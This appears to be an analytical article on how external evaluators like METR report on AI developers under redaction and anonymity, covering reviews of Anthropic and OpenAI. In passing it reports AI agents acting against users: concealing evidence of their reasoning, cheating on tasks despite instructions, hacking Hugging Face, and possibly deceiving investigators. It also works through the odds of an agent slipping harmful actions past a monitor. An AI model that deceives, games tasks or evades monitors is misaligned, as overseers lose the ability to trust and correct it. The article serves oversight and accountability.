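METR combined its findings on four companies in one report and left many facts unattributed, which made it less damaging for a company to disclose something embarrassing. When METR publishes an unflattering fact about a named developer, journalists can write about that developer and rivals can use the fact in a sales pitch. If the report attributes it to "one developer" instead, outsiders can only narrow it down to four companies. A participant can rule itself out, but that still leaves three. If only two companies had taken part, each could tell when an unattributed fact was about the other.

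Pooling gives no such protection when a finding applies to every company. METR reported that no participant's most capable model could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without writing them out. Readers therefore learn something about the architecture of all four companies' models, which companies normally guard closely. The companies presumably accepted this because it reveals little about how to build the models and is reassuring, since people can monitor reasoning that a model has to write down.

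The drawback is that readers can't compare the companies. METR noted, for example, that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power. Readers can't tell which developers are more thorough, though a customer, a regulator or a job applicant would want to know. The public also can't credit the most careful company or blame the least careful one.

The main conclusion has the same limitation. Its reassuring part is useful if it holds for every participant. The worrying part might apply strongly to two companies and only weakly to the others, but METR's short statement of it would read the same either way. Comparing this report with a later one could also be difficult, because a change in participants could improve the industry-wide picture even if no company had done anything differently.

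Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote in a forum post on types of third-party risk assessment that METR's report makes comparing developers "very hard (deliberately)". He thinks comparability is good for pressuring companies to behave better, but probably bad when the aim is to use private evidence to inform people about the overall level of risk, because it gives developers more to lose by sharing information.

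His argument seems right for a first report that depended on companies volunteering, because the company with the worst practices would have had the most to lose from a ranking and could have declined to take part. The argument is less convincing for a mature system of oversight, where identifying the worst company would be one of the main purposes.

Shlegeris also describes a problem with rating companies that disclose little. AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard of AI companies, initially gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind said the rating made the scorecard less credible. If the raters had used their best guess instead, a company with surprisingly poor security would have been better off not disclosing it. METR avoided this dilemma by not ranking the participants.

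METR anonymised only part of the report. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them from companies' public documents and private reports, and from its own tests. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) names the developer in two of the cases it describes. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and inserted code to erase evidence of how it had reached its answer. An Anthropic agent exploited a loophole in its task even though the programmer had told it not to cheat.

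METR could freely name a developer if the incident was already public, but it would have needed the company's permission if the company had reported the incident privately. A company that published more about its own failures could therefore be named more often in the report, which is one more reason not to rank companies by their named incidents.

### What was new

METR's earlier work with developers usually covered a single model or a single company document. In autumn 2025, for instance, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report. For the May report, it put the same questions to four competitors, tested unreleased models, and published without needing anyone's approval.

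According to METR, the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access allowed it to put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. This is plausible, because an evaluator that has tested only one model before release can't say much about what the company's other agents could do. But METR made the claim in a progress report partly addressed to its donors, so it probably describes the work favorably.

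METR again worked without these publication terms in October 2026, as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review and redact any part of it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to feedback but kept its conclusions. METR expected different terms in future engagements.

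Other evaluators were still negotiating for terms like those METR had in May. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators working inside them could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks who were cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. METR's reputation and existing relationships with developers may therefore have helped it get those terms.

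Charnock and colleagues treat the May report as a useful precedent for detailed disclosure, but they fault it for not marking each place where METR removed something. METR acknowledged only that some supporting context was missing from the public version. When a passage gives little support for a claim, the reader can't tell whether METR had no more evidence, thought the rest unimportant, or had to leave it out. A blacked-out line in a government document at least shows where text was removed and roughly how much.

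METR may have had good reasons for leaving out the marks. The report keeps companies anonymous, and a mark beside an incident could help readers guess which company was involved. METR also based the public text on the facts it had permission to use, so some omissions may have had no obvious place for a mark.

The missing context also makes it harder to assess how much of the argument the public can see. Shlegeris rated the May report's reliance on hidden facts as "slight", explaining that METR had not attributed facts to companies. That rating is fair if the removed context only added detail, but too generous if any of METR's conclusions depended on it. Without marks or a redaction statement for each conclusion, readers can't tell which conclusions, if any, did.

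## Redactions and the evaluator's word on whether they matter

METR put a redaction statement at the top of the May report. This is an evaluator's public statement on whether the material a company removed matters to the evaluator's conclusions. METR wrote that, apart from any redactions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing "important to our conclusions".

An evaluator can make such a statement because it saw the facts before the company removed them. Readers can then learn whether the evaluator thinks a hidden number matters, even though they can't see the number. Sato's forum comment on the GPT-5 report was an informal statement of this kind.

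For the May report, METR noted a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this was "a subjective judgment call". METR did not qualify the statement at the top of the report to reflect the missing context, so a company could remove a good deal of supporting evidence without changing that statement.

The statement is more than a formality, though, because METR sometimes gives an unfavorable one. In its November 2026 report on Anthropic, in a passage thezvi quotes, METR warned that the public version lacked some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions.

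### Three questions about a hidden fact

An evaluator that has seen a hidden fact can answer three questions about it:

- Is the redaction justified? The evaluator weighs the company's reason for secrecy, such as security or competition, against what the public would gain from the fact.
- Does the redaction mislead? The evaluator compares the published text with the full evidence and asks whether a sensible reader would come away with a false belief.
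- Would the conclusion stand without the hidden fact? The evaluator asks whether it would have reached the same conclusion from the rest of the evidence.

Whether a company has a good reason to redact a fact is a separate question from whether the evaluator's conclusion depends on it. A company has a good reason to hide how much computing power it used to train a model, and a report can omit the figure without misleading anyone. But an evaluator's belief that the new model is only slightly more capable than the last one might rest almost entirely on that figure. A company may have no good reason to hide an embarrassing incident, but the evaluator's conclusion would stand without it if the evaluator knows of ten similar ones.

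METR's phrase "important to our conclusions" is mainly about whether the conclusion would stand, although a hurried reader could take it as an answer to all three questions. It is also a little ambiguous, because an evaluator might mean that it would have reached the same conclusion without the redacted fact, or that readers can reach the conclusion from the facts that remain. Evaluators may also find it hard to know what they would have concluded without a fact, because people tend to be bad at imagining that they hadn't seen something.

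### A monitor that catches "most" attacks

Suppose an evaluator plants 100 attacks to test the system a developer uses to monitor its AI agents. The developer won't let the evaluator publish how many the system caught, but will allow the word "most". That word would be accurate whether the system caught 55 or 95.

These are very different monitors. One misses 45 attacks in 100 and the other misses five. If an agent has to get three harmful actions past the monitor to sabotage an experiment, and each action has an independent chance of being caught, the agent succeeds with probability 0.45³, or about 9%, against the weaker monitor. Against the stronger one the probability is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. (Real misses would not be independent, because an agent that finds one blind spot can use it again, so 1 in 8,000 is probably far too optimistic.)

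Now suppose the evaluator concludes that an agent could plausibly sabotage research without anyone noticing, and adds that the developer redacted nothing important to this conclusion. The claim about redactions could be true even if the redacted catch rate is 55%. The evaluator may have relied on a published fact, such as the monitor not covering agents that work on training code, which makes sabotage plausible whatever the catch rate.

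But "most" would still mislead many readers, who would take it to mean something like 80% or 90%. A customer considering the same monitoring system would badly overestimate how well it works. The evaluator's statement doesn't correct this, because it concerns only the evaluator's own conclusion about sabotage.

If the hidden figure is 95%, the evaluator could publish the same text with the same statement, and both would still be true. "Most" would then make the monitor sound worse than it is, so the developer would mainly hurt itself by withholding the number. Readers can't tell which of the two monitors they are reading about.

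The statement is more useful if the conclusion depends on the catch rate. If the rate were 55%, an honest evaluator would have to warn readers that the redaction matters, and readers who saw that warning beside a worrying conclusion could guess that the rate was low. If the rate were 95%, the evaluator would probably have reached a reassuring conclusion, and the same warning would suggest a high rate. Developers therefore have a reason to resist an honest statement, since it lets readers infer something about the redacted rate.

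Readers don't learn in either case whether the developer had a good reason for hiding the number. The developer could fairly argue that publishing 55% would encourage attackers, but the number might also just be embarrassing. The evaluator could tell the public which reason it found credible without revealing the figure. It could also ask to publish a range, such as "between half and two thirds", which would remove most of the false impression while keeping the exact number secret.

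### Marked redactions in Anthropic's reports

METR has answered these questions most fully in its reviews of reports Anthropic wrote about itself. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR.

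For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted text. It asked METR to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, the company's stated reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction was material.

The redactions were small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the status of some internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this publicly, which gave readers some assurance that the unmarked passages were complete. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed with both reasons. METR thought publishing the hidden details would have done little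 for transparency or safety and might have done harm.

Anthropic asked whether any redaction was material to METR's *disagreements* with the report. Read literally, the question doesn't cover a redacted fact that persuaded METR to agree, though the public would have at least as much reason to want to know about it.

METR said that only two redactions were material to its assessment. One removed an estimate of how much "effective compute" Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4 compared with an earlier model. Effective compute measures how much computation it would have taken to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The other removed details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR had recommended that Anthropic summarise this information, and the final report at least described what Anthropic had shared.

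This is more helpful than a general statement at the top of a report. Readers learned that METR relied partly on hidden evidence when it assessed Opus 4's capabilities and when it agreed that the low risk extended to Opus 4.1. Someone who distrusted that evidence could discount those claims and still accept the rest.

METR could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute. An evaluator can know that a claim matters, and agree that it should stay secret, without knowing whether it is true. At least one outside reader seems to have missed this. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* praised the redaction scheme and said that METR had verified the claims that the redacted evidence supported.

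The review also includes an example of how a company's mistaken first answer can make an evaluator's statement wrong. METR had sent Anthropic an assurance checklist similar to the one it used for GPT-5, and Anthropic replied that it had put only negligible training pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

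If METR had accepted the first answer, it could have told the public in good faith that nothing in the hidden answers was concerning. It tried to guard against such errors by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by publication, and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR published the checklist questions but did not have permission to publish the answers.

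METR applied the same four criteria a few months later to Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that report had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property protection. METR accepted these labels, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, but METR would have preferred the label "public safety and operational security".

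METR thought that revealing any of the five passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

These comments covered only the passages that Anthropic had removed from its report. METR had also asked the company more than two dozen questions, but it did not review whether Anthropic should have published the answers. Some of these private answers led METR to drop three criticisms and downgrade another from significant to minor.

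Readers can see why METR dropped two of the three criticisms. Anthropic had told METR that when the model cheated on a certain test, it usually wrote about doing so, and that the model had performed poorly on another test. The third criticism concerned a claim that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wrote only that Anthropic had shared some information about the cause. That undisclosed information resolved the criticism, but METR's comments on redactions did not cover it.

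Anthropic's private answers to METR did not always favour the company. Anthropic said that one of its experiments, on whether the model could secretly complete side tasks, had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR published this answer, which made it slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered problems.

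Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's review. During the redaction process, METR reworded one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how Anthropic had changed its training between two models. METR disclosed the change and said that the missing information was not "load-bearing" for any of its major conclusions.

### An unfavourable review with no redactions to judge

METR's May 2026 review was harsher and had less about secrecy. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the part of its February risk report on automated research. METR wrote that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, and that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey. METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

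A company can avoid a review of its redactions, deliberately or not, by writing a summary instead of redacting a full account. A summary has no removed passages to mark, so readers don't get the evaluator's opinion on whether the secrecy was justified, even though the company may have withheld more than it would have with a few redactions.

METR could still judge whether the published summaries were misleading, because its correspondence with Anthropic had given it more information about the survey and the monitoring. It found the summaries generally consistent with what it knew, with one important exception in the original version of its review.

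The exception concerned the staff survey, Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Five initially gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR therefore considered the published result inaccurate.

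METR had repeated the mistake in its March review, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It got the correct account only through later correspondence, so even an evaluator with non-public access can pass on a company's error until it happens to ask the right question.

The survey was also imprecise, in much the same way as the word "most". The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. METR said that, based on this question alone, the risk could be anywhere between 0% and 50%. Full disclosure of the answers wouldn't have narrowed that range, because the survey never collected the detail needed. Readers know this because METR had seen the questionnaire and described it.

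METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Private correspondence had moved METR somewhat towards that view, but it still needed evidence from outside the company. It relied heavily on its own tests of the model and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

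The May review is good evidence that evaluators can publish unfavourable findings under a company veto. Anthropic could have blocked the whole document, but it allowed publication and redacted nothing. METR also published two versions of the review, one covering Anthropic's report as METR had received it and the other taking into account the corrections Anthropic was expected to make. METR (2026) recommended reading the original, which was less flattering. A company that wanted to hide the criticism could have insisted that METR publish only the updated version.

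Anthropic had also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. A veto would have been easier to notice because people would have been waiting for the review.

This evidence is limited because METR criticised the quality of an argument while agreeing that the danger was very low, and a company can accept that kind of criticism fairly easily. A verdict that the model was too dangerous to use would have been a much harder test of Anthropic's restraint.

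These reviews also depend on someone asking for them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the company's next risk report, published in August 2026. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

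The evaluators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data, and they substantially expanded and revised their report both times. The investigation was still short by METR's standards. The Decoder reports that METR had said a full investigation of such an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months.

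OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and a large collection of messages between agents. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They also could not directly access data on OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

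A redaction statement covers only what a company removes from the public report, so it can't tell readers about material the company never showed the evaluator. The investigators tried to check for such gaps by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the record of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. The check was sensible, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the records. OpenAI also attested that the records were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

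The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the break-in. They warned that these agents were often unreliable and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. This also somewhat weakens any statement about redactions, because an evaluator can't judge the importance of a fact that its software didn't show it.

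OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work at a high level. Beyond that, it could redact any non-public information. If OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on how to describe the omission. If they couldn't agree, the investigators could still use the redaction statement to tell readers that something important was missing.

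Wijk and colleagues wrote at the top of their report that, except where they explicitly noted it, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". One redaction they noted was that, for intellectual property reasons, OpenAI had removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

With the words "except where explicitly noted," the investigators vouched only for the unmarked removals and left open whether the marked one was important. Many readers would probably want the missing information about how OpenAI trained the model more than anything else in the report, because it could help explain why the model behaved as it did.

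That question was outside the investigators' remit anyway. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about matters such as the models involved, the agents' reasoning and whether agents had tried to conceal their actions. The scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to fix the problem. A redacted fact about the safeguards would be unlikely to count as "important to our conclusions", because the investigators had agreed to reach no conclusions about safeguards. By limiting the questions, a company can make it easier for evaluators to state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

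The investigation also covered a narrow range of dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators give 26 June as the formal start of the period, but virtually all of their data came from 7 July or later. On the same day, OpenAI published its own 37-page account, which covered events before and after the attack. The investigators had not seen that account before publication and did not confirm its claims.

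OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and the investigators responded by making corrections and changing some of the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They may well have agreed with every change, and comments from people who know the systems can improve a report. But a redaction statement covers only removed facts, so readers can't use it to judge whether the company's comments softened the text. METR specifically said in earlier notes on its OpenAI evaluations that company review had not changed the tone.

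Some readers thought the terms were too restrictive. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for demanding them and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The criticism seems to describe the terms fairly, although OpenAI extended the visit twice and provided more data than it had at first.

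Evaluators may not be allowed to make a redaction statement. METR and Redwood had weaker terms for their test of OpenAI's monitoring system, which ran from 21 July to 11 August and overlapped with the Hugging Face work. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators indicate whether redactions are material, but METR and Redwood could not even independently disclose any redaction. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

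## When the public must trust a conclusion without its evidence

When an evaluator warns that a company has removed important evidence, readers still have to decide how much of the conclusion to believe. METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic is the hardest case so far. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

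### Facts that readers can see but not check

In his forum post on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris describes two ways to tell people how much risk a developer poses. An assessor can use only facts that the audience already knows or is allowed to know, or can study the developer's private information and share only the conclusion. He calls the second approach "evidence-laundering", but says he doesn't mean it as a criticism and will probably pick another term because this one sounds so negative.

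Shlegeris's test for laundering is whether a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report doesn't state. A report can pass even if readers can't verify any of its facts. For example, if METR publishes an unreleased model's benchmark score, outsiders can't rerun the benchmark and have to trust that METR isn't lying, but Shlegeris wouldn't count that as laundering. He would count a report that stated only that, based on private facts, things look fine.

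Readers have to trust the evaluator more when it publishes only a conclusion than when it publishes a score. With a score, they rely on METR to report the number honestly and on Anthropic to supply the right one, and can then decide for themselves what it means. If METR publishes only a conclusion, they also rely on its judgment about which facts were relevant, how much weight each deserved and whether there was an innocent explanation, and honest, careful people get such judgments wrong quite often.

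False factual claims are also easier to catch than bad judgments. An Anthropic employee who knows a model's true score would notice if the published one were wrong, and anyone can test the model once the company releases it. But few single facts could refute a judgment such as "AI is probably responsible for most of the speedup".

Stated facts are also useful for questions the evaluator never asked. An economist could use a series of benchmark scores to study something METR had no interest in, but could do very little with METR's overall verdict.

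Shlegeris classifies several past projects by whether they relied on undisclosed company facts. He says METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report did, as did a test of Anthropic's monitoring systems, while the scorecard AI Lab Watch did not. He puts tests of dangerous capabilities by METR and the AI Security Institute in a separate category for assessors that hide their own information. Those assessors presumably keep some of their tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them.

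Some conclusions in METR's November report rest on numbers that anyone can read, but others rest mostly on material that Anthropic removed.

### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent a further speedup. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data. The project was separate from the embedded evaluation that Anthropic announced in the autumn.

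METR had much broader access than in its earlier work. According to the passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, it saw benchmark scores for internal models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training had become, staff numbers, figures for computing power, internal surveys and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

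Two Anthropic researchers met frequently with METR, collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR believed they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. METR could hardly have finished in 11 weeks without this help, but it meant that METR relied on Anthropic for part of the analysis as well as the data.

METR's main conclusion was a subjective judgment that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

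The best-known number in the report, the 1.9-fold increase since October 2025, was measured with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include the uncertainty from METR's choices about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

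The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the recent gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. Readers can debate these explanations only because METR was able to publish the 1.4, and an outsider who favours the first can reasonably conclude that METR's headline estimate is too high.

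METR's best guess, which it called substantially uncertain, was that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. That figure is a share of the increase in Anthropic's pace, not of all its progress. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8 and everything else added 0.2, so without AI the pace would be about 1.2. If the true pace is 1.3, AI added 0.24, and if it is 3, AI added 1.6. AI's contribution could therefore vary almost sevenfold even if the 80% were exactly right.

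Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported both headline numbers in two sentences. It kept METR's tentative tone by writing that 80% of the acceleration "could be" due to AI, but left out the ranges. News summaries usually have to omit ranges, which can make a guess about causes sound about as solid as a measurement.

METR listed reasons its estimate of the speedup might be too high or too low. It might be too high if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if the index gives too much weight to tasks that a computer can grade. NDTV reports that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. The estimate might be too low if some growth rates had recently risen again, or if more of the research was about to be automated.

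### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. It also removed the detailed description of the data it had shared, so the public version has only a summary of that data. According to NDTV, the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which goes further than the redaction statement in its May report. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secrets they protected. METR said the table and other notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

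The most serious loss was probably the analysis of bottlenecks, the parts of research that AI labour can't speed up and that therefore limit the whole process. If AI agents write the code for an experiment in an hour but the experiment still needs a week of computing, computing time will soon limit the pace of research. Whether such bottlenecks exist largely determines whether a twofold speedup leads to a fourfold one or fades.

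METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It also wrote that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view. As Zvi points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis. Readers therefore can't see what information changed METR's mind about the most important question for the future, and an expert on chip supply or training data who might have spotted a mistake can't check the analysis.

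METR wrote that the redactions made it hard for the public to weigh the evidence, reconcile it with evidence from other sources and reach its own conclusions. It added that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal given how much is at stake.

Zvi inferred more from the redactions, reading METR as implying that it had published only the argument it was allowed to make and had a stronger one it couldn't publish. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from METR's statement. METR said the redacted evidence was more informative, but also that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Evidence can be informative because it complicates a conclusion, so readers can't tell whether all the redacted evidence supports the headline conclusion.

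Anthropic did let METR reveal some private material that was awkward for the company. On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the report Anthropic had released in August. METR had read both the public report and a private version. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

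The public and private versions of the August report differed in tone. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by the commentator Markus Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had produced a considerable speedup but said it had not yet reached twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

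Anthropic's public sentence probably stated its best guess fairly, but it was a poor guide for readers, who could have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's work shows how an evaluator with access can help, because it let the public at least read and argue about several facts they had never seen.

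### Anthropic's defence and its critics

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, and he accepted that this made it harder for others to check METR's work. But Anthropic had decided that "sharing exactly what is driving the speedup isn't the right thing to do". He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

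The roadmap argument is strongest for methods. If Anthropic has found a way round a shortage of training data, a rival that learned how could save months. The argument also applies to some of the bottleneck analysis, because a rival that knew which obstacles turned out to be unimportant would know where to spend its money.

That argument is less convincing for evidence about the size of the speedup. Rivals could already learn from the public report that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and that METR thought AI was the main cause. A more detailed estimate might not have helped them much more, though only someone who has seen the removed pages could say.

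Anthropic would want to keep a valuable method secret for commercial reasons even if it had no safety concerns, so readers can't tell which of McCandlish's two reasons led to any particular deletion. In the description it gave METR for publication, Anthropic mentioned only the risk of accelerating other developers.

Anthropic's decision to let METR publish the main conclusion is fairly weak evidence of the company's restraint. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and many investors would be pleased that it was improving its products twice as fast as a year earlier. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic had more reason to dislike the companion review, so the publication of that review is better evidence of restraint.

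The critics mostly accepted that Anthropic has real secrets, but objected to how little it left unredacted. Brinsa complained that the public had received the conclusion without the evidence. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, noted that Anthropic had redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Zvi wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report.

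He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. This is a good reply to McCandlish, whose roadmap argument is about publishing the details to everyone. If a committee read them in private, a second group could judge the evidence without rivals seeing it. The committee would need technical staff able to follow the analysis, and it would have to prevent leaks.

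Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead worked out what followed from the public version of the report. She works for METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. She examined a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety commitments. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Rodriguez explains that, by that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

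Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Readers can follow every step of her argument, but two of its premises are METR's judgments about the pace and its cause, so any error in those judgments carries over to her argument. METR's baseline was the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and if Anthropic was unusually slow in that period, a doubling of that pace could fall short of what the policy requires.

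According to Cotra, Anthropic also made a related admission in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in such a filing, which gives some reason to believe the statement. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of there, because they are more likely to get into trouble for leaving one out.

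McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where the company stood against the policy. There was no sign of it by early December. Instead, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay about slowing down AI development. He wrote that Anthropic would start training its next model in January, at least six weeks late, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build a more capable one.

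These promises gave little to readers who wanted evidence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or would see the new one, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is exempt from the 14-day rule. The blog's author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its S-1. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

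### Sorting the claims by what outsiders can check

An outsider can test METR's claims to very different degrees.

| Claim | What an outsider can do | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress in general has sped up since 2023 | Fit trends to public benchmark scores | Very little |
| Anthropic's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Refit the published scores and try other starting dates | The scores of unreleased models and the choice of benchmarks |
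| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Compare rough outside estimates | Anthropic's internal figures |
| Staff feel about 12 times as productive | Compare surveys of other technical workers | What staff understood by the question |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Examine the published part of the reasoning | Most of the evidence and METR's weighing of it |
| No significant bottleneck will appear within 12 months | Wait and see whether progress slows | The analysis, which Anthropic redacted |

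Outsiders have good public data on the first claim. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, tested four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of them. The data best fitted a faster trend for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Their trend was roughly two to three times as steep as the trend for other models.

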